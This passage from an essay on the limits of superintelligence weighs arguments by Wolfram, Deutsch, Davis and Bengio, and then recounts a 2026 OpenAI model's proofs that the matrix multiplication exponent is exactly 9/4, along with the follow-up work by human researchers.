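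A related result in computer science is that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. Wolfram holds a broader version, his Principle of Computational Equivalence, under which even very simple systems can have this kind of generality. He still asks what new abilities might come with brains much bigger than ours, since artificial neural networks seem to have passed a series of thresholds in ability as they grew.

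"Given enough time and memory" is a large condition. A person who does one step a second with pencil and paper would need 63 years to match one second of a 2 GHz processor's work. And if universality leaves no room above Einstein, it also leaves none between him and the village idiot, who can follow simple instructions with a pencil too. So it can't be a measure of what people mean when they call Einstein brilliant.

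Deutsch's claim is harder to dismiss because it is about understanding rather than following instructions. But even if he is right, he has ruled out only quality superintelligence, the one of Bostrom's forms whose ideas would be beyond us. A mind that could do a century of humanity's work in an afternoon would still far outperform the best humans.

### Elephants and mice

The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether greater intelligence would bring greater power. Bostrom expected a supercomputer's relation to us to be like a person's relation to a mouse. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" He pointed out that Bostrom traced human power to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity, but ignored the much larger increase before humans appeared, which brought no such power. Neuron counts support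 this point, since chimpanzees have about 400 times as many neurons as mice but have never come close to controlling the planet.

Some readers of the summary answered, much as Henrich would, that human power comes from culture, which could build up only once our ancestors' brains passed a threshold. One reader thought that people 20,000 years ago had abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. Another replied that those people had already spread across the world, which chimpanzees never did.

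If the threshold explanation is right, an elephant is a poor model for AI, because elephants are below the threshold and a machine that has learned from human writing starts above it. But the explanation also weakens Bostrom's analogy, because a species can cross this threshold only once. There may be another threshold further up, but we can't tell from the history of our own species.

Bengio suggested that AI might hit a wall of complexity. Brundage quotes him as saying that this wall could explain why elephants and whales aren't superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours. One example of such a wall is a problem with *n* yes-or-no choices, which has 2ⁿ possible combinations. If a machine tries them all, making it ten million times faster lets it handle only 23 more choices in the same time. If all hard problems were like this, Bostrom's fast parts would bring little gain. Bengio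 thought we might end up with computers about as smart as people but with much quicker access to knowledge.

However, intelligent minds try to avoid checking every combination, and a better method can let them solve larger problems. How much larger depends on the problem.

### Tasks with a ceiling

Some tasks leave no room to improve on the best programs. In 2007 the Chinook team proved that English draughts is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a perfect program. Chess isn't solved, and engines rated hundreds of points above Magnus Carlsen's peak are still improving, so nobody knows how much better chess play can get.

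Predictions about chaotic systems, such as the weather, face a different kind of limit, because small errors grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately extends useful forecasts by about 20 days, since errors take about ten doublings to grow 1,000-fold. Another 20 days would require measurements 1,000 times more accurate again. A brilliant forecaster can make better use of the measurements but can't recover details that nobody measured.

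### The exponent of matrix multiplication

In autumn 2026 OpenAI published two proofs that together establish the exact limit on how efficiently matrices, or grids of numbers, can be multiplied. Experts had worked on this problem for more than half a century. The textbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications for two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns, and the question is how small that exponent can get.

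According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the mathematician Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but found that seven are enough. A larger matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 grid of blocks, and the same method can be repeated within each block. For n-by-n matrices, this reduces the number of steps from roughly n³ to n raised to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81. By the late 1980s, others had lowered that exponent to about 2.376. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that improvements since 1987 had been small and extremely difficult to obtain. The record in 2026 was 2.371177.

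That October, an unreleased OpenAI model proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This lowered the bound by 0.121, about 28 times as much as people had lowered it since the late 1980s. The proof was 13 pages long, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). It showed that fast methods exist but did not construct one.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned it into an explicit method. The basic trick gets the results of *c* + 2 polynomial multiplications from only *c*. It mixes the polynomials so that, when you add up the products, most of the terms cancel. This leaves a gap of zeros in the middle of the answer, and an extra product fits into the gap. The cost is that the mixed polynomials are slightly longer than the originals. After many repetitions, the method reaches any exponent above

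(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/*c*)

With *c* = 10 this is 2.367, already below the old record. With *c* = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as *c* grows.

On November 24, OpenAI posted a proof that no method can do better. Any exact calculation built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. The Russian news article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) outlines the argument. A faster method would make it possible to shrink circuits that check lists for repeated entries below their minimum possible size. OpenAI also published a Lean version of the proof that covers only calculations without division. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson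 was less surprised by the number 9/4 than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2. The answer contains *n*² numbers, so the exponent clearly had to be at least 2, and many researchers had expected it to be exactly 2.

The table shows how much room for improvement the experts had left, for 10,000-by-10,000 matrices. It leaves out the constant factors in each method.

| Method | Exponent | Multiplications |
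|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen (1969) | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Best known before October 2026 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| Ceiling | 2.25 | 1 billion |

Experts had covered 84% of the distance from the textbook exponent to the ceiling. At this size, a perfect mind could have improved on their best result by a factor of only about three, but the experts hadn't managed that in decades of trying. Even that gain is only theoretical, because the constants are so large that Pass calls the algorithm "galactic".

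People could understand and improve the October proof once they had it, which gives Deutsch's view some support. Pass's version appeared within a month, and soon afterwards Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, simplified the argument and extended it from complex numbers to every number system of the relevant kind. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) includes a proof that the same ingredients can't give a lower exponent. But people had failed to find the October proof themselves, and a mind that regularly finds such things first is more capable in the sense that matters for the claim that there is room above the best humans.

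The November proof has been harder to understand fully. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that it contains a second major result, which OpenAI hadn't announced. By their analysis, one step shows that circuits for checking a list for repeats must grow faster than the list. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Williams said the problem had been "almost a black hole for research" since the early 1970s, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the result before publication.

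Even an exact ceiling applies only to the task as stated. A clever mind can't beat the ceiling, but it may notice that it doesn't need to do that task. For example, someone who only needs to check a finished matrix product, and can accept a tiny chance of error, can use random tests that take about *n*² operations. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) shows that checking the product with certainty has the same exponent as computing it. For the matrices in the table, certainty takes roughly a billion operations, compared with 100 million for the random tests.
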